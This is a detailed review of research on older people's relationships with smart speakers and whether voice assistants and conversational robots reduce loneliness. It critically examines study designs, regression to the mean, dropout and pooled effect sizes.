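| Assistant | 6 | A practical helper, with little social or emotional contact |
| Quasi-other | 6 | A social presence, though they keep in mind that it is a machine |
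| Companion | 15 | Valued company that gives social and emotional support |
| Friend | 9 | A comforting, intimate relationship that seems to go both ways |
| Lover | 3 | A deep emotional bond, either platonic or romantic |

The table counts papers, so one in which two owners called Alexa a companion counts as much as one in which hundreds did. The table therefore does not show that more owners see the device as a companion than as an assistant. Griffin and Powell also cite an analysis of 55,502 Amazon reviews, of which about 2,000, or 3.6%, described some kind of relationship with the device. Some of these reviewers were probably joking, such as one who wrote that with Alexa around there was no longer any need to get married. Reviews are also a poor basis for estimating how common such relationships are, because nobody had asked the reviewers about them.

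The spectrum combines how fond people are of the device with how far they forget that it is a machine, but the two need not go together. In a study by Corbett's team, a woman who said good morning and good night to Alexa every day felt "a kinship" with it and also said, laughing, that she knew it was a machine. She fits the companion category because of her affection and the quasi-other category because of her awareness.

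If the device substitutes for human company, lonelier people should be further along the spectrum towards seeing it as a friend. Griffin and Powell found that users who lacked company were more likely to call the device a companion, but none of the 30 papers aimed to classify relationships in this way. Peter, who was not lonely and thought of his speaker as a future friend, would be an exception to the expected pattern.

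### Living alone and insecure attachment

Living alone is the most obvious common cause. It makes loneliness more likely, and it could encourage friendship with a device even in people who are not lonely. Someone who lives alone has nobody else at home to talk to and can chat to Alexa without feeling foolish in front of family. Twelve papers in Griffin and Powell's review cite living alone as an influence on these relationships.

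The reviewers also point out that none of these studies sampled the general population to find out who came to see the device in social terms. Researchers recruited groups they already expected to benefit, such as older people living alone, and then found companionship among them. Old age, isolation and living alone also tend to occur together, so these studies can't show which of them matters. A better test would compare lonely and less lonely people who all live alone. If living alone explains the link, the lonelier people should feel no closer to their speakers than the others.

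Insecure attachment, a lasting difficulty with feeling safe in close relationships, may also explain the link between loneliness and friendship with the device. Griffin and Powell borrow a hypothesis from research on television audiences. People with an anxious style want closeness and fear losing it, so they should form parasocial bonds more easily, while people with an avoidant style should hold back. The replication with 178 people gives some support for the role of attachment anxiety, which predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

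The Würzburg results fit this only in part. The students in the friend cluster reported more fear of closeness and less trust in other people, which sounds more like avoidance than a craving for intimacy. Perhaps a device appeals to people who fear closeness because it cannot reject them or ask anything of them. In that case, wariness of other people could have caused both their loneliness and their higher friendship scores, without either affecting the other.

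Griffin and Powell suggest that moderate use might ease loneliness, while an intense bond could deepen it by replacing human contact. They call this a hypothesis because the evidence they cite concerns other media and chatbots, not smart speakers.

### Using repeated surveys to separate the explanations

If researchers measure loneliness and friendship at least twice, they can use a cross-lagged panel model, the method behind the finding that practical use did not lead to social use. The two equations are:

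later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier friendship + error

later friendship = c × earlier friendship + d × earlier loneliness + error

A positive d fits substitution, because people who start out lonelier than others later feel closer to the device than their earlier friendship scores would predict. A negative b fits relief, and a positive b fits dependence.

Suppose a study finds a = 0.6, b = −0.2, c = 0.5 and d = 0.3. The table applies these values to three hypothetical users. Scores are in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average and 1 is well above it.

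| | Loneliness, first survey | Friendship, first survey | Predicted loneliness, second survey | Predicted friendship, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Tom's predicted loneliness, for example, is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. He starts out as lonely as Ruth but feels closer to his assistant, and he ends up 0.2 less lonely than she does, which is relief. Tom and Sam start out equally close to their assistants, but Tom is lonelier and ends up 0.3 closer to his assistant than Sam does, which is substitution.

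Both processes operate in this example, and they pull the overall correlation in opposite directions. If the same values hold from one survey to the next and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between loneliness and friendship at any one time settles at:

(ad + bc) / (1 − ac − bd) = (0.18 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.30 + 0.06) ≈ 0.11

People who feel closer to the assistant would therefore be slightly lonelier than average, even though the assistant is making them less lonely. A researcher who surveyed them only once might conclude that the assistant was harming them.

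The model can also mislead, because it mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. Suppose that loneliness and friendship have no effect on each other at all. Half of the variation in each score comes from one lasting trait, such as insecure attachment, and the other half from unrelated ups and downs. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.5, whether they come from the same survey or from different ones. The standard formula for two predictors gives:

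b = d = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

Although loneliness and friendship with the device don't increase each other, the study would appear to show that they do. This is because a single friendship score measures the underlying trait imperfectly. The loneliness score adds information about the same trait, so it helps predict later friendship even though loneliness doesn't cause it.

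A newer form of the model solves this by comparing people with themselves. It estimates each person's usual levels of loneliness and friendship, and applies the two equations only to departures from those levels. If Ruth usually scores 50 on the UCLA scale and 3 for friendship, and her loneliness rises to 56 in March, researchers check whether her friendship score is above 3 in April. Sam usually scores lower than Ruth on both, but this no longer affects the result. The model needs at least three surveys, because two aren't enough to distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary change.

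A bereavement could still distort the results. It could make Ruth lonelier in March and leave her at home with only Alexa to talk to in April, which would look like substitution even if loneliness wasn't why she talked to it. If the assistant's company helps for only an evening at a time, researchers could also miss the benefit entirely with monthly questionnaires, and would need to ask people how they feel several times a day.

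The existing data are not sufficient to estimate the model. The Würzburg team measured friendship repeatedly but loneliness only once. One study in Griffin and Powell's review, by Blocker, Kadylak and Rogers, used both a loneliness scale and a scale of companionship with Alexa, but its seven participants are far too few.

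## Loneliness before and after receiving a smart speaker

Several research teams have asked whether people are less lonely after they receive a smart speaker. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, gathered 17 studies with before-and-after data on machines that converse with older people. Eight covered voice assistants, chatbots and other systems without a robot body.

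Jones and colleagues at the University of Nebraska and Chen and Spaulding in Kansas scored loneliness on a scale before and after people received a speaker. For two months, Park and Kim (2022) followed 291 older people who lived alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) summarises their study. *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being* (McCloud, 2022) reports on residents of subsidised housing in Georgia, and Amazon published a British survey of people aged 65 and over. The Georgia and British results come mainly from asking people whether the speaker had made them less lonely.

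| Study | People | Time with speaker | Measure | Result | Fall in baseline standard deviations | Lost before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska pilot | 16 | 4 weeks | UCLA, 8 items (1–5) | 2.22 to 1.99 | 0.55 | None reported |
| Kansas study | 105 | 6 months | UCLA, 20 items (20–80) | 47.3 to 36.5 | 0.91 | 27 |
| Park and Kim | 291 | 2 months | – | Less lonely among frequent users | – | – |
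| Georgia study | 39 | 3 months | Direct question | 23% agreed it made them less lonely | – | None reported |
| British survey | – | 4 weeks | Direct question | 81% said it made them less lonely | – | – |

A dash means that the review or announcement describing the study gives no figure.

The sixth column divides each fall in loneliness by the standard deviation of the first scores, which allows a rough comparison between scales. The result is 0.55 for Nebraska (0.23 / 0.42) and 0.91 for Kansas (10.87 / 11.94). By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The Nebraska figure overstates the change because the participants started with similar scores, which made the standard deviation small. As a share of the possible range, loneliness fell by 6% in Nebraska and 18% in Kansas.

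### The Nebraska pilot

The 16 participants lived alone in flats in an independent living facility, where residents have company close by. The researchers set up an Echo in each flat and showed the participants how to use it. For the first four weeks, participants had to give it at least five commands a day. The researchers could see every request through a linked account, and on days 7, 14 and 21 they reminded anyone who had fallen short.

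Average loneliness fell by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.8 points in total across the eight items. That is roughly equivalent to each person moving two answers by one step. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.01). The participants were not very lonely to begin with, as their initial average of 2.22 was well below the scale's midpoint of 3. The team had not selected people for loneliness and acknowledges that some may not have been lonely at all.

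Participants completed the second questionnaire at the end of the four weeks of compulsory use. Use was optional for the next four weeks, and they used the speaker much less. There is no loneliness score for week eight, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted without the reminders.

### Why the greetings result is fragile

Jones and colleagues also used a multiple regression to test which kinds of talk went with larger falls in loneliness. This method estimates how strongly each predictor is linked to an outcome while holding the others constant. The predictors were the participants' numbers of greetings, questions or comments, polite requests and reactions, plus how much they had used computers and apps in the week before the study. Only greetings significantly predicted the fall (β = 1.08, p < 0.05). The researchers conclude that treating Alexa like a person directly affects loneliness.

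Six predictors are too many for 16 people. Six columns of random numbers would have explained 6/15, or 40%, of the variation in the falls in loneliness on average. The real model explained about 82%, which is more than chance would easily produce. But the individual coefficients are unreliable, because one or two residents can determine which predictor appears to matter. For example, if a woman who said good morning to Alexa every day also had a visit from her daughter just before the second questionnaire, the regression could attribute the visit's effect to the greetings.

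The size of the coefficient suggests the same problem. A β of 1.08 means that a participant one standard deviation above average in greetings had a fall 1.08 standard deviations larger than average, other things being equal. When predictors are unrelated, β cannot exceed 1. Greetings must therefore have overlapped with something else in the model, probably the questions and comments, which have a coefficient of −0.43. If the same people greet Alexa and ask it how old it is, the regression has little data for separating the contributions of the two habits.

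The model doesn't account for how lonely residents were at the start. Lonelier residents greeted Alexa more, with each extra point of starting loneliness associated with 43 more greetings over the eight weeks. They also had more room to improve, and regression to the mean would lower their scores more than other residents' scores. Greetings would then be associated with larger drops in loneliness even if they had no effect.

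The size of this false link can be estimated. Starting loneliness correlated with greetings at about 0.65. If people's loneliness scores on the two dates correlate at 0.7 and have the same spread, starting loneliness correlates with the later fall in loneliness at √((1 − 0.7)/2), or about 0.39. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.39 gives an expected correlation of about 0.25 between greetings and improvement, even if Alexa had no effect. That is too weak to explain the whole result. The team could have removed the false link by adding starting loneliness as a seventh predictor, but it had too few participants to do so.

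### A second paper on what is probably the same group

Just over two years later, two members of the Nebraska team and a colleague published what looks like a second study. *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants* (Yan, Johnson and Jones, 2024) reports on 15 people who followed the same schedule, with reminders sent on the same days.

| | 2021 paper | 2024 paper |
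|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 15 |
| Ages | 77–96 | 77–96 |
| Average age | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Women, men | 11, 5 | 11, 4 |
| White, Black | 15, 1 | 15, 0 |
| Loneliness at the start | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| Loneliness after 4 weeks | 1.99 | 1.98 |

If one Black man were removed from the first group, its counts of men, women, white and Black participants would exactly match the second group's. His scores would be about 2.5 before receiving the speaker and 2.1 at week four, which are unremarkable (16 × 2.22 − 15 × 2.20 for the first score, and the same calculation for week four). The 2024 paper does not report reusing earlier participants, and it describes recruiting in several cities, while the 2021 paper mentions a single facility. Even so, two separate groups would be very unlikely to match this closely. A review that included both papers would count the same people twice.

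In the 2024 paper, loneliness fell by an average of 0.22, with a t value of 2.57. This gives a standard error of about 0.086 (0.22 / 2.57) and a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.40. In standard deviations, the fall could be anything from almost nothing to a large improvement.

Yan and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the fall in loneliness. Participants who spent more time with the device improved more (r = 0.46), while the number of words they said to it was not clearly related to improvement (r = −0.10). This would fit the idea that a voice or music in the room is what helps, since someone who plays the radio all afternoon spends a lot of time with Alexa but says very little. But the team tested only for a positive correlation, and an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08. People who were already in better spirits may also have kept the music on for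 longer.

The paper goes on to argue that talking helped indirectly, by increasing the time people spent with Alexa. The link from words to time was 0.65, and the link from time to improvement was 0.91 once words were held constant. For these to be consistent with the overall correlation of −0.10, there must be a further link of about −0.69 between words and improvement:

0.65 × 0.91 − 0.69 ≈ −0.10

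Taken literally, this means that among people who spent equal time with Alexa, those who talked to it more improved much less. Fifteen people are too few to support that conclusion or the indirect benefit, which comes from the same calculation. If the two papers describe the same group, its members' loneliness fell slightly, but the data cannot show whether greetings, music or something else caused the drop.

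### The Kansas study

Chen and Spaulding studied 105 people who had much more reason to be lonely. They received home care in mostly rural parts of eastern Kansas and rarely or never left home without help. They were 73 on average, and most had several chronic illnesses. Each received an Echo Show, Amazon's smart display, and training in setting reminders, playing music, making calls and getting the news. Research assistants surveyed them in their homes at the start and again after six months.

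The average UCLA loneliness score fell from 47.3 to 36.5. Chen and Spaulding class 89% of participants as moderately to severely lonely before they received the speaker, and 65% of those who remained afterward.

The fall of 10.9 points is the difference between an average for all 105 participants and a later average for only the 78 who completed the last survey. Of the other 27, two had died, four could no longer answer because of cognitive decline, and 21 had withdrawn. The 78 are 74% of the original group, although the paper gives the figure as 80%.

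The researchers found no significant difference in starting loneliness between the 78 people who stayed and the 27 who left. With groups this small, however, only a difference of more than about 5 points would have been significant. If those who left had been 5 points lonelier, those who stayed would have started at about 46.1 instead of 47.3, and 1.3 points of the apparent improvement would have come from lonelier people leaving. The better figure to use is from Chen and Spaulding's regression, which accounts for each person's repeated scores, age, sex, race and illnesses. It estimates that loneliness fell by 9.27 points, or 0.78 standard deviations.

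Dropout could also have inflated the average fall in loneliness, because people who found the device useless or felt worse had more reason to withdraw. If the 27 who withdrew had not changed at all, the average fall across all 105 people who received a device would be 9.27 × 78/105, or about 6.9 points. That assumption is pessimistic, but a home care agency deciding whether to buy 105 devices would want to know the average for everyone who receives one.

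The spread of the scores changed even more than the average, with the standard deviation falling from 11.9 at the start to 6.2 at the end. If the device had helped everyone equally, the spread would have stayed the same, so the loneliest people must have improved far more than the rest, unless those with extreme scores dropped out. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, someone who started at 59 would be expected to end at about 41, while someone who started at 35 would end at about 32.

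Perhaps the loneliest people benefited most from having a voice assistant at home. But participants might also have given more moderate answers the second time, when they knew the study and perhaps the interviewer. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the narrower spread well. People who were having an unusually bad month at the first visit would be closer to average at the second, but others would be having a bad month by then.

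For privacy reasons, the team did not record how much people used the Echo Show, so it is unclear whether heavier users improved more or how many people were still using the device after six months. The team also measured depression and quality of life, but the paper's follow-up results cover only loneliness.

### How much scores would fall without a speaker

Some of the fall in Kansas could be regression to the mean, and a short calculation gives its likely size. If two scores from the same person correlate at r, people who start some distance from the population average will on average keep only the fraction r of that distance:

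expected second score = population mean + r × (first score − population mean)

If the population mean is 40 and the correlation between the two scores is 0.7, a group that starts at 47.3 would be expected to score 40 + 0.7 × 7.3, or about 45.1, the second time. That is a fall of 2.2 points even if the speaker has no effect.

Both figures are assumptions. The correlation of 0.7 is close to the 0.72 that Maher and colleagues found for the three-item scale over about two weeks, but it could well be lower over six months. The table shows how far loneliness would fall without the speaker under other assumptions.

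| Assumed population mean | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 35 | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |

Even the largest of these is well short of the 9.3 points in Chen and Spaulding's regression, and further still from 10.9.

Regression to the mean may not have occurred. It would move scores toward the average for the people the study could have recruited, not for older Americans in general. Homebound people may well average about 47, because being unable to go out makes people lonely month after month. In that case the Kansas group was typical, and regression to the mean would not have lowered its average. Chen and Spaulding recruited through home care services without requiring a particular loneliness score, which makes it less likely that they selected people who were lonelier than usual at the time. Some may still have volunteered because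 they were feeling low that winter.

The same is true of the Nebraska pilot, where the team did not select participants for loneliness and the average score was low. Other explanations deserve more attention in both studies.

### Visits, expectations and the time of year

People may behave or answer differently because they know they are being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Chen and Spaulding list this as a limitation. They tried to reduce it by telling participants that the study was about Alexa's effect on well-being, without emphasising loneliness. That was sensible, but participants still knew that a device was being tested, and the people questioning them were from the team that had provided it. Someone given a free smart display may feel ungrateful saying that she is as lonely as before.

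Attention can also reduce loneliness itself, not just the score. A person who rarely leaves the house gets company from a visitor who sets up a device, explains how it works and can be called when something goes wrong. The Nebraska participants had less contact with researchers, but they had a new daily task and people who noticed if they hadn't done it. Any of these things might reduce loneliness even without a speaker.

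In *Can healthcare apps and smart speakers improve the health behavior and depression*, Kim (2023) studied older people registered at public health centres who carried out health tasks for six months, using either an app and a smart speaker or the app alone. Both groups' health and behaviour improved, and the speaker's conversation and music brought no extra reduction in depression. If Kim had followed only the people with speakers, their improvement would have looked like an effect of the speaker. The study was not randomised, and its listed measures do not include loneliness.

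The Kansas study also ran from winter into summer. Data collection lasted from December 2023 to August 2024, and each participant had the device for six months, so the first surveys must have taken place by about February and the last ones in about June or later. A Kansas winter can keep visitors away and make it harder for a frail person to go out, even with help. Chen and Spaulding mention the season and extra attention from caregivers as possible causes. The season is less of a concern in the Nebraska pilot, which compared scores only four weeks apart.

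These influences could add up to several points on the UCLA scale, and the Kansas data cannot separate them from the effect of the device. The improvement is too large to dismiss as regression to the mean, and the Echo Show probably helped at least some participants. But the study does not show whether the device accounts for most of the fall in loneliness or very little of it.

### Frequent and occasional users

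Park and Kim's study partly addresses this problem by comparing people who used a smart speaker to different degrees. According to Zhang and Qin, frequent use was associated with reduced loneliness after two months, while depression fell among both frequent and intermittent users. If everyone had similar contact with the researchers over the same months, neither that attention nor the season can easily explain why frequent users did better on loneliness.

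However, the participants chose how much to use the speaker, and people who use a new device every day differ from people who don't. They may hear better, have a relative who helps with the technology, or be less depressed to begin with. Feeling better could also lead to more use, since a person whose mood is improving may take more interest in a new device. And finding a clear improvement only among frequent users does not by itself establish that they improved more than the others. If one group's score falls by 3 points and the other's by 2, the first fall may be statistically significant and the second not, even though the two falls differ by only one point.

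Depression fell even among people who used the speaker only occasionally. This is a reason for caution, because the season, the novelty of taking part or regression to the mean could produce the same result. With 291 participants, the study is much larger than the Nebraska pilot and makes a link between regular use and reduced loneliness more credible, but it can't establish that telling people to use their speakers more would make them less lonely.

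### Asking people whether the speaker helped

Amazon, which sells Echo smart speakers, announced that 81% of participants in a British study said Alexa had made them feel less lonely. The announcement was part of a campaign with the broadcaster Angela Rippon. A research company, Thinks Insights & Strategy, gave Echo devices to people aged 65 and over recruited by the charity AbilityNet. Participants had help setting up and using the device, and gave interviews just before the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. In the announcement, Amazon does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group.

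A person's statement that "Alexa made me feel less lonely" is different evidence from a change in their score on a loneliness scale. With a scale, people answer questions about their lives on two occasions, without any mention of the device, and the researcher calculates the change. If people are instead asked directly whether the device made them less lonely, they have to remember how they felt a month ago, judge the change and decide what caused it. The direct question also suggests an answer, which is awkward to reject when someone has just given you an Echo and shown you how to use it.

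The survey's other results suggest a smaller benefit. The share of participants who said they sometimes or always felt isolated fell by 19 percentage points, from 54% before receiving Alexa to 35% after four weeks. The other 46% did not report feeling isolated even sometimes at the start. Since 81% of participants said that Alexa had made them less lonely, at least 27% must have belonged to both groups. Feeling isolated and feeling lonely are not identical, so these people weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, but many of those who credited Alexa with reducing their loneliness may not have been very lonely to begin with.

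McCloud's team put almost the same statement to 39 low-income people who lived alone in a housing complex for older people in southern Georgia. After three months with a speaker, 9 (23%) agreed that it had made them feel less lonely, 8 disagreed and 19 were neutral. The neutral option may explain part of the gap with Amazon's survey, but even without the neutral answers, only 9 of 17 (53%) agreed.

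Staff in Georgia phoned the participants every week, kept help-desk hours and ran three workshops, so lack of attention cannot explain the cooler response there. Most participants (28 of 39) wanted to keep the speaker. Nearly half (19) said it gave them another voice to talk to, and one called it "a little friend", but only 7 said it had made them feel closer to their families. People can evidently enjoy having a voice in the flat without concluding that they are less lonely.

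In Tang and colleagues' Michigan study, loneliness scores fell even though most participants reported no change in social connection. Questionnaire scores and participants' own reports can therefore disagree in either direction. People may overlook a gradual improvement that shows up in their scores, or their scores may change for reasons unrelated to the speaker.

McCloud's first survey also asked about loneliness, and the final one repeated its measures of health and well-being, but the paper doesn't report whether loneliness changed. The team may have been more interested in whether people could use the device. But if researchers are more likely to publish a change when it is large, the drops in loneliness in Nebraska and Kansas will overstate how much loneliness usually falls.

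Researchers could make before-and-after studies more informative with little extra work by measuring loneliness twice, a month or two apart, before handing over the speaker. This would show how much scores change without the speaker. Much of the regression to the mean would occur between those two measurements, along with some of the effect of being visited and questioned. Further measurements after the researchers stopped calling would show whether an improvement lasts. In a South Wales study described by the British Psychological Society (BPS), researchers are interviewing 100 older people at three points, but there is no comparison group because all of them receive a speaker.

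## Trials with a comparison group and what they show when pooled

The choice of comparison group determines what a trial can show. If one group gets a speaker with a screen and the other gets a speaker without one, the trial can show whether the screen matters, but not whether either speaker reduces loneliness.

The randomised trials closest to this subject do not isolate the effect of having a voice assistant on loneliness. Two of them gave everyone an Alexa device. Two others included people who received no device, but both tested a health programme, and only one of them measured loneliness. The clearest result on loneliness comes from a study of a robot that spoke replies written by people.

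Random assignment also avoids a problem with Park and Kim's comparison of frequent and occasional users. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were lonelier at the start used the speaker more often, so the frequent users had more room to improve. It also reports that depression did not fall significantly in either group, which contradicts Zhang and Qin's summary of the same study.

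### When everyone gets an Alexa device

Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared two Amazon devices in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*. Sixteen people received an Echo Show smart display, and 18 received an Echo Dot, which has no screen. All lived alone in independent living facilities and agreed to use the device for at least 30 minutes a day for 12 weeks. They followed a timetable of greetings, riddles, music, meditation, jokes, a guessing game and calls to people they already knew.

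The team averaged the 20 UCLA items, so scores ran from 1 to 4. The median change was −0.45 with the Echo Show and −0.15 with the Echo Dot, equivalent to falls of 9 and 3 points on the usual 20–80 scale.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people take in more when they can both see and hear something. A simpler explanation is that the Echo Show let residents see their families during calls. Jones and colleagues do not report whether people who made more video calls improved more, so the reported data don't show which explanation is right.

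The Echo Dot result is more relevant to ordinary smart speakers, but it is weak. The 18 people in that group had an average change of −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to +0.04, so the fall could be due to chance.

The difference between the devices is also less certain than it looks. To stop neighbours from influencing each other's results, the team gave everyone in the same facility the same device. Residents of one building share staff, activities and the same winter colds, so their scores tend to move together, and 34 of them provide less information than 34 unrelated people. The usual correction divides the sample size by a design effect:

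design effect = 1 + (people per facility − 1) × ICC

The ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation that lies between facilities. The paper does not give the number of facilities. If there were four, with eight or nine participants each, and the ICC was 0.05, the design effect would be about 1.4. Correcting for this clustering by facility, which the published test does not do, would raise the p-value from about 0.04 to about 0.09.

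Some of the printed figures don't agree either. Average loneliness fell by 0.20, from 1.85 to 1.65, but the two groups' average changes imply a fall of 0.27 across the same 34 people. For social support, the two methods give rises of 0.21 and 0.46. Each pair should match, so either there is an error or the figures cover different sets of participants.

The second trial, *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested personalisation with 50 people who lived alone and had chronic muscle or joint pain. All received an Echo Dot and were randomly assigned a standard or enhanced routine to start twice a day for 12 weeks. The standard routine had a general greeting, a meditation, a game, music and jokes. The enhanced routine greeted people by name, offered a meditation for the part of the body that hurt, and matched the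 music, games and humour to their preferences. People with the enhanced routine started 75% of their scheduled sessions, compared with 60% in the standard group.

The loneliness results appeared in a separate paper, and two summaries describe them differently. According to Zhang and Qin, loneliness fell significantly in the enhanced group. USC's *AI Useful in Helping Older Adults who Experience Pain and Depression* (2025) reports that it fell significantly in both groups, then singles out the enhanced group. Neither summary gives figures or a direct test between the groups, so it is unclear whether personalisation helped.

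An interim report on pain shows why the direct test matters. In *Interactive Voice Assistant Routines*, Shade, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that average pain fell among the first 37 participants, but the size of the fall did not differ significantly between the groups. Both routines may have eased pain equally, or pain may have fallen for reasons unrelated to Alexa.

### When one group gets no device

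Landucci and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Wisconsin, randomising 269 people aged 60 and over who had chronic pain and at least three other long-term conditions. One group received a Google smart display, another a touchscreen laptop, and the third only its usual medical care. Both devices ran ElderTree, a programme with lessons on pain, exercise videos, discussion groups and private messages. The team later added weekly video meetings.

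After eight months, the change in loneliness did not differ significantly between the display and laptop groups, or between these two groups combined and the people with no device. The main outcomes, pain and quality of life, also showed no overall benefit.

This trial is the best evidence that giving older people a smart display does not automatically make them less lonely. But it doesn't isolate the display's effect, because the comparison with no device combined the display with the laptop. The researchers also selected participants for their pain rather than their loneliness, so many may not have been very lonely at the start.

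People did not use the programme much on the display. They opened it on an average of 19 days in the first four months and 10 in the next four, compared with 28 and 17 for laptop users. These counts exclude other uses of the display, such as asking Google for music. The display's dictation handled one sentence at a time and made errors that were hard to correct, so people with a display largely avoided the discussion groups, the part of ElderTree most likely to introduce them to others.

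A Brazilian trial had a more encouraging result on a different outcome, distress. AJMC's *Smart Speaker Improves Mental Health, A1C in Older Adults With Diabetes* (2026) reports that Matzenbacher and colleagues randomised 112 people aged 65 and over with type 2 diabetes. Half received an Echo Dot with a programme to support their mental health and diabetes care, and half continued with usual care. After 12 weeks, 103 people provided results. Average distress on a 20-question scale was 6.29 in the speaker group and 7.75 in the usual-care group, a difference of 1.46 points (95% interval 0.19 to 2.73).

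Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers about distress but is less likely to explain their blood tests. Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) was 0.48 percentage points lower in the speaker group, so the programme probably changed how people looked after themselves. That may also explain the distress result, since people whose diabetes is under better control have less to worry about. The trial can't separate the effect of the health programme from that of having a device to talk to, and lower distress doesn't necessarily mean less loneliness.

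### A robot with people behind it

The randomised trial closest to this topic with loneliness as its main outcome took place in and around Tokyo. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited people aged 65 and over who lived alone and had at least a moderate score on a three-item loneliness scale. They randomised 73, and 68 completed the trial. Their average age was 82, and 64 were women. Half had a small robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks. The others received nothing during that time but could have the robot afterwards.

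| UCLA loneliness (20–80) | Before | After 4 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot group (34) | 41.2 | 37.4 | −3.7 |
| Comparison group (34) | 39.3 | 38.9 | −0.6 |

Loneliness scores fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the comparison group (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9). The comparison group's average fell by only 0.6 points, even though its members were selected for being lonely and regression to the mean should have lowered their scores.

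Unlike a smart speaker, BOCCO emo sent recordings of what participants said to a human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to say aloud. Operators were available day and night. Relatives could also send messages from their phones, and the robot delivered greetings, quizzes and reminders without being asked. Participants exchanged messages with it about five times a day.

The trial therefore tested something closer to a befriending service than to Alexa. Murayama and Takase argue that the result probably applies to automatic robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. But they report that participants found the conversations authentic because people had written the words. One participant, a 90-year-old woman, said that talking to BOCCO was like talking to a person.

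The robot did not seem to replace other company. Participants in both groups had contact with friends and relatives about 37 times a month before and after. However, the interval around the difference runs from about 8 fewer contacts to 8 more, so a moderate change in either direction is possible.

SECOM, a company that provided the service, funded the trial. Its staff delivered and collected the robots and gave out the questionnaires. Participants filled these in by themselves, which limits the pressure to give pleasing answers, but they knew whether they had received a robot.

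A later analysis gives a second look at the effect. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, combined the original robot group with the comparison group's own four weeks with the robot. Across all 67 people, loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points. Since the original 34 had fallen by 3.7, the other 33 must have fallen by only about 1.5:

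(67 × 2.6 − 34 × 3.7) / 33 ≈ 1.5

The second group improved less than half as much as the first, so the true effect may be smaller than 3.1 points. However, the paper's regression shows the second group improving more. Adjusting for other characteristics could reverse the order, but a mix-up in the labels seems at least as likely.

People who beforehand had less social contact improved more, as did those who were lonelier. Murayama and Takase warn that regression to the mean may explain part of the greater improvement among lonelier people. They also note that neither result shows who benefits from the robot, because this analysis had no group without one.

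### Hedges' g

Reviewers often pool trials using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the result:

g = (device average − comparison average) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

In the Tokyo trial, the final averages were 37.4 in the device group and 38.9 in the comparison group. The pooled standard deviation was 10.9, and N, the total number of people, was 68. So g is −1.5 / 10.9 × 0.989, or about −0.14. A negative value means that the device group was less lonely. An effect of 0.2 counts as small.

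An effect of −0.14 looks small for a result that the researchers found significant. The robot group started almost two points lonelier than the other group, and comparing final scores ignores this. Reviewers can compare the changes in scores instead, and the size of the effect depends heavily on that choice and on which standard deviation they divide by.

| Difference | Divided by | g |
|---|---|---|
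| Final scores (−1.5 points) | Standard deviation of final scores (10.9) | −0.14 |
| Changes (−3.1 points) | Standard deviation of starting scores (11.2) | −0.27 |
| Changes (−3.1 points) | Standard deviation of the changes (5.6) | −0.55 |

The same 68 people can therefore yield a negligible, small or medium effect. The middle row is the easiest to interpret because it accounts for how lonely people were at the start and compares the improvement with the ordinary spread of loneliness. When two meta-analyses, which statistically combine several studies, report different averages, part of the gap may come from how the effect was calculated.

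### Pooling the before-and-after studies

Satake and colleagues had planned to compare people who used conversational devices with people who did not. Too few studies had two suitable groups, so they pooled only the changes within the device groups. Across ten studies, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). The average reduction was 0.48 for robots and 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) for systems without a robot body, such as voice assistants and chatbots.

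The figure for the second category corresponds to roughly three points on the 20–80 UCLA scale. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but not less biased, since it still includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. None of the studies had outcomes assessed by someone who did not know who had used a device (blinded assessment).

The review also includes both Nebraska papers, which probably describe the same people, but their samples are too small to change the average much.

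*Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 280 studies, covering programmes of all kinds and for all ages. In its 118 studies without a comparison group, loneliness fell by 0.38 standard deviations, so the fall of 0.35 for conversational devices looks typical. The devices may be causing this improvement, but the same result would appear if people tended to report less loneliness after joining almost any programme.

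In the 122 randomised trials in the same meta-analysis, the average effect was larger, at 0.50. The two sets of studies tested different programmes, and psychological treatments, which seemed to work best, may have been more common in the randomised trials. The larger effect is therefore not good evidence that studies without a comparison group understate the benefit. The reviewers rated the certainty of these estimates as low or very low.

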